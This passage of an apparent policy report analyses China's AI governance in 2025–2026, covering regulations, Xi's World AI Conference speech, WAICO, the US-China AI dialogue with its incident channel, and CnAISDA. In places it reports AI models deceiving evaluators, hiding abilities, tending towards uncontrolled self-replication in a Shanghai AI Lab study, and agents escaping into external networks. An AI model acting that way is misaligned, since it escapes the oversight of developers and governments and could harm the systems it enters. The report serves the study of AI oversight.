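China's binding AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public. Zhao told The Indian Express that the key question under the 2023 generative AI measures is whether a company provides such a service in mainland China. If it does, it may have to complete a security assessment and a filing before launch, and afterwards it must manage content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also examine how the company trained the model, including its training data, annotation and algorithms.

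This arrangement gives regulators a company to hold responsible and a chance to refuse permission. It is less suited to the dangers that TC260 added in 2026. A model can deceive its evaluators or escape from a test before the public has used it, and a developer could use a self-improving system for its own research without offering it as a service. The rules for the training stage deal with data and algorithms but do not require anyone outside the company to check for such behaviour during training. The American developer Anthropic has proposed such outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, but American law does not require them either.

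Another gap concerns open-weight models. Zhao noted that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Yet TC260 acknowledges in its third edition that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can fix every copy at once.

Officials have moved faster on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Under the joint guidelines of May 2026, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Both The Straits Times and Outlook India describe these as requirements, but neither mentions a penalty. In July 2026, TC260 issued a guide to deploying agents securely, and on 18 September it opened consultation on a guide to developing them. Zhao classes both as practice guides, which are not mandatory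 standards.

### No general AI law

China had no general AI law as of September 2026, and no public date for one. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. By late 2025, *AI Safety in China* concluded that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not an urgent priority. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who led the drafting of one unofficial version, acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether the country needed such a law yet.

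The most recent official statement is slightly more encouraging. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. But research is an early stage, and the legislature had already promised it for 2025. Sun was also speaking to foreign governments, and his ministry does not draft domestic technology law.

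### Many documents, few enforceable duties

There is a strong case for doubting that officials made loss of control a priority. Two years after the plenum, they had described the risk in three successive frameworks, but the duties that companies could be punished for ignoring still concerned content, data, network security and public launches. In November 2025 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT also found that Chinese evaluations focused more than foreign ones on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

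Testing is unfinished even for more familiar problems. In a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei said China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. Wang is a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, which helped to write the third edition. Regulators who cannot yet test safeguards routinely are unlikely to catch a model that hides its abilities.

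But the existing tests go beyond political content. CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for errors and misuse in cyberattacks, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab studied self-replication, one of the dangers in TC260's first edition. They put 21 language models in situations where an agent might benefit from copying itself, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication, according to Concordia AI. Neither study shows that a regulator would keep a risky model off the market.

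In China, voluntary guidance often comes before binding rules. Sheehan and Singer compare the AI Safety Governance Framework with the voluntary AI risk guidance from the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulation much faster. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement the framework four months after the first edition, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second edition, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

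Labelling is a weaker precedent for frontier risk than for AI policy in general. It helps regulators control information, which they have cared about for years, and companies can comply fairly cheaply. Nobody has yet shown that the same process works as quickly for a danger that is hard to measure and that CAICT ranks below data leaks.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which will be a better test of the sceptic's case. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, Outlook India reports. If the final version requires developers to show that an agent will stop when told to and cannot leave its test environment, the sceptic's case will be much weaker, but a standard limited to data protection and account permissions would support it.

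The framework's lack of legal force matters less to experts than to companies. A Chinese researcher who writes about deceptive models or recursive self-improvement can now cite a text that TC260 produced under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. In the third edition, TC260 also calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic AI risk, which helps anyone proposing work with foreign scientists. The same paragraph makes promoting innovation the "first priority", and the clause on export controls leaves scholars who favour restricting chips for safety reasons in as difficult a position as before.

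## Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference, July 2026

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It was the first time he had attended in person since the event began in 2018, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026). His most substantial remarks on AI had previously come from Politburo study sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. This time the government published the full text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), in Chinese and English on the same day.

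### The four observations

Xi began with questions, including "How to get along with thinking machines?", and then offered four "observations" on what all countries should do.

The first was about openness. Xi wanted countries to encourage open source and sharing, and to use AI in both old and new industries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought his support for open source was notable because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. Frontier models are increasingly expensive to train, which makes closed, paid products more attractive to companies, and powerful open models are riskier to release. Xi mentioned neither problem. Arcesati cited media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models, so the policy may be less settled than Xi made it sound.

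The second observation, on risk and control, is covered below. In the third, Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. He was talking about exchange between cultures and raised no technical problem, though safety researchers also ask what values an AI system should have. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that Beijing would apply the principle of diversity to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models.

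In the fourth observation, Xi endorsed an "important role" for the United Nations and urged help for developing countries to prevent a "new historical injustice". He also called for countries to align their AI strategies, rules and standards, almost exactly as in the 2025 readout. As in 2025, he did not repeat the 2023 Initiative's line about preventing risks together. The nearest equivalent is a general offer, at the end of the speech, to work with all parties to meet AI's "challenges".

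### Human control and loss of control

In the second observation, Xi asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", prevent malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control". The last phrase comes from the 2023 Initiative. He also called for every country to have laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same list he had given Chinese officials in April 2025. In Chinese, he asked countries to "promote the building of" these systems, which is slightly weaker than "put in place" in the official English translation.

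Near the end of the speech, outside the four observations, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati knew of no earlier case in which Xi had mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI, although he had raised the danger in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. In Chinese, Xi tied these measures to the pace of progress, saying that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it and the more promptly they must improve their safeguards. The official English version mostly loses this link, which matters because it gives experts a reason to ask for new safeguards after every jump in capability. The word "precisely" is also a warning against regulating too much.

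The kind of control Xi had in mind is uncertain. Arcesati notes that Chinese officials have used the word for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. To her, an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal seemed to extend human control to preserving human judgement and power. She thought "inherent" risks might hint that Xi was worried about flaws in model design. But two months later TC260 listed foreign export controls among AI's inherent risks, so the word alone is weak evidence of that worry.

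China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' long official readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), and Xinhua's short summary both leave out Xi's sentence on loss of control. The full text was publicly available that day, so the omission does not amount to a retraction, but the editors evidently did not consider the sentence one of his main points. Both versions kept his demand for human control and the objection he attached to it.

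### "Overstretching the national security concept"

Xi ended the second observation by asking countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Overstretching the concept means restricting something as a security threat when the threat does not justify the restriction. He also objected to any country putting its own security ahead of everyone else's.

He named no country, but few observers doubted that he meant the United States. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* calls the clause "a clear rebuke of American policy". InfoCom's Greek report *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) discusses it alongside the American blacklisting of the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and the chip controls of 2022, which Washington justified on national security grounds. Shortly before the speech, Ma reports, President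 Trump had accused China on prime-time television of a huge theft of election data.

The official English version joins the two halves of the observation with "in the meantime", which makes the objection sound temporary, but the Chinese word, *tongshi*, means "at the same time". Xi did not make action on AI risk conditional on an end to export controls, and in September China agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States. However, in this observation he asked countries to act "jointly" only in opposing the overstretching. A government could therefore do what he asked about risk by building its own warning system, without sharing anything with anyone.

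The first half of the pair supports anyone who argues that governments should guard against AI escaping human control. The second half limits how they may do it, because no country may treat its own security as more important than another's. If China and the United States told each other about serious AI accidents, compared methods for testing models or accepted the same limit on a dangerous kind of training, both would be safer and neither would rank above the other. A plan to deny China chips so that American developers stay ahead would violate the second half, even if its supporters sincerely believe that a large lead would give those developers time to make AI safe. So would a bargain that let China buy chips only if it accepted inspections from which American laboratories were exempt.

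In 2023 China objected mainly to the means of restriction, such as exclusive groups and coercive measures. Xi now objected to the usual justification for them, which makes it harder to defend chip controls as a safety measure. This is especially hard in Chinese, because "national security" and "AI safety" share the word *anquan*. A scholar who defended export controls in the name of AI *anquan* would seem to be stretching the concept Xi had warned about.

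Still, national security can be overstretched as a concept only if it has a proper scope. An expert could argue that keeping bioweapon instructions out of a public model falls well within that scope, especially if every country accepts the same rule. The word "maliciously" in the Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative leaves room for a similar argument.

Foreign critics could also use the clause against Beijing. The Central Committee put AI oversight in the national security part of its 2024 decision, and DigiChina describes "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" between the two countries before the conference. A Chinese scholar would take a considerable risk by making that argument in print.

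### What Xi repeated, added and dropped

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Readout, April 2025 | Speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | "Always under human control" |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Measures to "forestall" it |
| Precautions | Testing by risk level; AI that is easier to explain and trace | Monitoring, warning and emergency response, for Chinese officials to build | The same three systems, for all countries |
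| Misuse | Terrorists, "extreme forces", criminals; prudence with military AI | Not mentioned | "Abuses and malicious use", with no culprit named |
| Foreign restrictions | Opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures | Not mentioned; China should make its own chips and software | Opposes overstretching national security |
| International body | Discussions within the UN | Not mentioned | WAICO, with an "important role" for the UN |

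The table shows gains for experts who worry about loss of control and losses for those who work on testing or military AI. Xi also described the risks more mildly than in 2025. In the English text, he uses "unprecedented" for the pace of innovation and says AI brings "great opportunities as well as challenges to governance".

The English translation makes the speech sound more concerned with safety than it is. Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A few lines later, the old slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" becomes "safe, secure and controllable", which translates *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure" and omits "reliable".

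### From a proposal to an organisation

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the agreement that created WAICO. China had proposed such a body on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (Wang, 2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote at the 2025 conference on the same day.

The 2025 conference also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April Xi had said only that AI can be such a good. The plan's stronger wording favours spreading AI widely and gives little support for holding back a dangerous model. In 2026 Xi returned to the diplomats' older usage, in which China provides public goods relating to AI.

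The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By 12 August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi was citing 38 founders.

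*Интеллектуальное большинство*, a 2026 column by Anna Sytnik in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed up to WAICO. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also stayed out, so only seven of the eleven BRICS countries signed. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, a month before signing up to WAICO. The United States has since drafted a warning that it may expel countries that join a competing Chinese system.

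The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that, according to China's Foreign Ministry, China was the first to ratify. The Russian government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian decree.

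WAICO's safety role is modest. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article, lists four purposes. Three concern access to AI and cooperation in developing it. The fourth is to address AI risks collectively and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". But none of the six functions he lists is specifically about risk. Members are to:

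- match supply with demand for AI
- build capacity in poorer countries
- align strategies, rules and standards, and share best practices
- work together on research and open source
- promote global governance in step with the UN
- cooperate with other international organisations

Safety would fit best under the third function, since members could agree on a standard for testing models. These functions give members no power to inspect a laboratory or require a developer to report an accident. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so it doesn't address the 2023 Initiative's concern with military use. The two permanent organs are a council and a secretariat, and Sytnik points out that neither has a standing independent body of scientific advisers.

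Each member has one vote. The council seeks consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Such a majority could adopt a safety standard over one government's objection, which would not be possible under the consensus procedure favoured in the 2023 Initiative. Companies and individuals may also give money if the council approves. Sytnik found no limit on the share of funding one donor may provide and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest, a weakness in a body that may set standards for the companies that fund it.

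Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. This description is generous to China, which in the Initiative had supported only discussions within the UN about a new institution. WAICO is a separate organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

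### A safety commitment or a bid for developing countries?

Xi's concrete promises at the conference were all about development, and he announced no money for safety research. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, build AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

These promises fit Schaefer's view that WAICO is China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks the offer may appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in making. But China's earlier attempts to set up such organisations have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in this one. Costigan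 also thinks the developing world is the real audience. Jiang Tianjiao (2026), a scholar at Fudan University, makes the official case for the policy, arguing that AI should be a shared resource and that a few countries should not monopolise it.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group pays more attention to the risk language. Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech or mention it in passing, she writes. Xi had also discussed it at more length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu attributes the change to China's progress in AI. Officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, she argues, but a country near the frontier that wants to lead has to engage with the fears of foreign scientists and governments. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

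Xi warned the Politburo about loss of control in January, and his remarks at the science conference also had a domestic audience, so his language about risk is probably not meant only for foreigners. He probably meant both the concern about control and the bid for leadership, but so far he has put China's money and diplomatic effort into the bid for leadership.

Two developments would strengthen the case for a safety commitment. The first is more testing of models' capabilities before release in China, along with stricter rules on what companies may publish, both of which Schaefer expects. The second is a WAICO body for dangerous capabilities, which the organisation's council could create under its power to set up subsidiary bodies. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and some members welcomed the idea, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran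 proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian diplomat at the same meeting attacked technology restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", and called for affordable access to computing power and AI models.

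## The AI dialogue agreed with the United States, 2026

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November 2023 and May 2026 Xi had agreed with American presidents to hold government talks on AI, but the leadership's main texts on AI risk did not name the United States as a partner. Chinese experts who wanted the two governments to work together therefore relied largely on general phrases about human control or the responsibilities of major countries. After September they could present their ideas as advice on a standing dialogue whose next session was already planned.

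### From Geneva to Washington

At a summit in California in November 2023, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

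Sources differ on what the Beijing summit settled. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" meant mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported in September that the leaders had discussed an official dialogue in May but had not formalised it. The three accounts are compatible if Xi and Trump approved the idea and left the details for later.

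After Guo's statement, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy told AFP that the two sides could share experience of managing AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment. He also thought that discussing advanced chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The second suggestion is notable from a scholar at a leading university, because Chinese officials had complained about chip export controls alongside almost every offer of cooperation since 2023.

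Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China denied the accusation. Despite the dispute, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

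The Chinese government treated the dialogue as part of trade talks. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent had held the "first" dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, where a diplomat led the Chinese delegation. Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026) reported that when a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would meet, its spokesperson referred the question to the "competent department".

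This arrangement gives the talks a senior Chinese lead, since He sits on the Politburo. It also makes them part of a schedule of meetings that both governments want to keep. But it puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and chips. Either side could withhold incident reports to gain something on trade, and a trade dispute could interrupt the reports when a dangerous incident made them necessary.

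### Two accounts of one agreement

On 25 September Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own list of outcomes. The article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
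|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry replied on 26 September that it valued and respected the American wording and that all parties could keep discussing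 the matter as the technology developed, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The ministry did not deny the American claim or adopt the term.

China had good reason to keep the term "AI". The leadership's fixed formulations, from "safe, reliable and controllable" to human control, all use it, and a new term would have raised the question of whether they still applied. The Chinese name also keeps the subject broad. Under "risks and benefits related to AI", a Chinese official or a scholar can raise escaped agents, lost jobs or poorer countries' access to technology.

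Xi spoke in general terms at the White House on 24 September, saying that China and the United States, as major AI powers, had the ability and responsibility to develop and manage AI well, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*. The 2023 Initiative's passage on the special duties of major countries had covered only military AI, whereas Xi applied the idea to AI as a whole and named the two countries.

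On 29 September, four days after the White House published its list, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. Chinese sceptics could easily cite his remark against any ambitious proposal.

### The incident channel

Neither government's text defines an incident. Bessent had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security, but the published wording is not limited to those. The broader wording may have suited China, since Xi had warned in July against overstretching the concept of national security, but no official has given that reason. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

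The clearest case for the channel came from that summer's escapes, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Australia, into a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if such an agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and have no quick way to learn that nobody had ordered it. LaRoche noted that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

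Paul Triolo told VOA that for a channel to work, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need technical staff for the task. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do great economic damage, such as an AI system disabling a hospital in an unintended cyberattack.

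China is partly prepared to meet the first of Triolo's conditions. Because it already requires network incidents to be reported, the authorities would probably learn of an intrusion by a runaway agent. But they might not learn of a model that deceived its evaluators inside a laboratory, in which case the government could not pass on a warning.

Past hotlines give some reason for doubt. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao, who was more hopeful, told The Straits Times that the channel did not require strategic trust first, only that both countries admit they were vulnerable. He recommended named contacts, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents, to help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

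The agreement helped scholars like Sun by linking emergency response with international cooperation, two subjects Xi had treated separately in his speeches of April 2025 and July 2026. Experts who propose that China and the United States warn each other about dangerous AI can now cite an outcome of Xi's own summit.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent described his hopes for the next talks in a speech in New York in November. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he wanted to build the alert channel and to exchange standards for testing large models. The Straits Times quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models "before their release". Neither government had mentioned testing before release in its September text.

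Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi thus made human control, which the 2023 Initiative had treated as a task for developers, a joint task for China and the United States. His statement is more useful to an expert who wants cooperation on loss of control than the September agreement, which mentions risks without naming any.

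The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more than those of September. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the first version, a person might have to approve each strike an AI system selected, whereas under the second a commander could approve the whole operation and leave the rest to machines.

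Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Chinese officials may have thought the general phrase on human control covered such limits, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as a firm commitment. A Chinese scholar would be safer citing the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons than Bessent's interview.

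The dialogue led by He and Bessent is separate from the leaders' meeting. Only Taiwan's United Daily News seems to have given a date for its second session. Its article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants in several rounds of preparation. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place, no results are known, and there is no evidence that either side cancelled it.

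Meanwhile, relations over chips had worsened. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Xi called for coordination three days after the new restrictions, so he evidently did not make their removal a condition for talking about AI risk.

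### Yuyuan Tantian's agenda

The most detailed Chinese agenda for the November round came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. On 2 October it published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). The writer had spoken to a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and participants in unofficial talks, and found more optimism about cooperation than a few months earlier. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November.

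The post suggests three directions. The first is a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, including which situations count as a "major risk" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The writer argues that later coordination is impossible without common definitions. The second is for the two sides to agree which incidents of a model escaping or getting out of control to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The third is to put AI governance within wider exchanges between the two countries, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

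The second suggestion goes well beyond the September agreement. A communication channel leaves each government free to stay silent, while the post calls for obligations and consequences for breaking them. The writer also argues on scientific grounds that reports are needed to build a record of cases, and that nobody can learn how the risks develop without that record. The Chinese government has not adopted any of this as its position, but the post comes from a state-affiliated account and cites a source close to the negotiators, so other experts could reasonably conclude that the subject was open for discussion.

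### Liu Chong's proposal and the fear of containment

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, went further. He reportedly proposes that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks, adopt response levels instead of a fixed red line, and reach a common understanding of when developers should slow or halt training. This is a second-hand outline, so it is better evidence of the subjects he could raise than of his exact position on them.

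Shared terms are also the first item on Yuyuan Tantian's list. Response levels are an alternative to the red lines that scientists have often proposed, meaning abilities or behaviours that no AI system should ever have. A red line is simple, but governments have to agree in advance on exactly where it lies, and a model just short of it triggers no response. With levels, governments could exchange information when a model shows a worrying ability, test it jointly if the ability grows, and reserve a halt for the worst cases. Chinese officials already use response levels in other emergencies, and TC260's 2025 guide sorts AI incidents into four levels.

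Levels also have a weakness, because each government would be tempted to rate its own company's model one level too low, and the two could argue about the rating while training continued. Once both sides have accepted a fixed line, they have less to argue about.

The idea of slowing or halting training is the most striking part, because it conflicts with the old slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. If China alone paused, it would fall further behind. A common understanding with Washington partly avoids this problem because both countries would stop under the same conditions, but whichever country was ahead would stay ahead.

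That is one way safety talks could become a form of containment, a danger Yuyuan Tantian has reportedly warned about too. The United States could propose a limit that its own laboratories had already passed and Chinese ones had not. It could also use incident reports to learn how capable Chinese models are, or make access to chips depend on inspections in China. Some American statements make the worry understandable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September essay calling for a safety slowdown that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

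Yuyuan Tantian also published the constructive October agenda, with its demand for binding incident reports, so the difference between it and Liu is not simply one between opposing and supporting cooperation. A China Daily editorial on 12 November supported the AI dialogue as a way to manage risks, but also accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. The warning about containment is therefore better understood as a condition on cooperation than as a rejection of it. An expert may even propose a halt in training, provided it binds both countries and does not lock in an American advantage.

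The publication of both suggests that the leadership had not settled the details of what China wanted from the talks, or at least did not mind public discussion of them. That discussion may not have been open to everyone. Liu works for an institution close to the security services, whose minister had written about AI risk in 2025, so Liu had less reason than a university lecturer to fear that a proposal for dealing with Washington would look disloyal. His article may also have been partly meant for American readers, to test a proposal that officials could later disown. Either way, other scholars can now cite him, which makes it somewhat safer to bring up slowing or halting training.

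Most proposals for the dialogue will probably be more modest. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), published by Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had asked for almost the same thing two weeks earlier, and Chinese regulators already require assessments before public launch. Neither the September texts nor the published accounts of Shenzhen mention slowing or halting training, so an expert who agrees with Liu on that point still has no leadership text to cite.

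## The China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025

In February 2025, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented abroad as China's AI safety institute. They justified it as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative, so it is an example of experts using a leader's general statements to found an institution.

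### A vacant role and several candidates

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI. The best-known ones test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute started with £50 million a year and now has over 100 full-time staff, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the most detailed study of CnAISDA.

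By November 2024 nine countries and the European Union had formed a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists explanations for this that observers offered in private. Chinese agencies may have moved slowly, or the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded partners". Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

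China did have people doing the work. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommended five Chinese bodies to foreign institutes:

- CAICT, for testing models
- Shanghai AI Lab, for technical research
- TC260, for standards
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, for international cooperation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also for international cooperation

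CAICT tested models for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about loss of control. Elmgren and Guest thought Gao Wen's Peng Cheng Lab was less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military.

None of these bodies could speak for the others, and several groups wanted to be the one that did. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute, and some people took the plenum's oversight clause the next month as encouragement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

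Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led a Beijing city institute. In September he showed a UN audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The China Cyberspace Security Association also set up an AI committee. Its chairman came from the national internet emergency centre and its vice-chairmen from BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, according to ijiwei's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*.

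### The launch in Paris

The association held its first public event on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi's special representative, but academics presented the association. Xue Lan chaired the event. He introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in talks with institutes abroad, according to Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

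The eight founding members fall into three groups:

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
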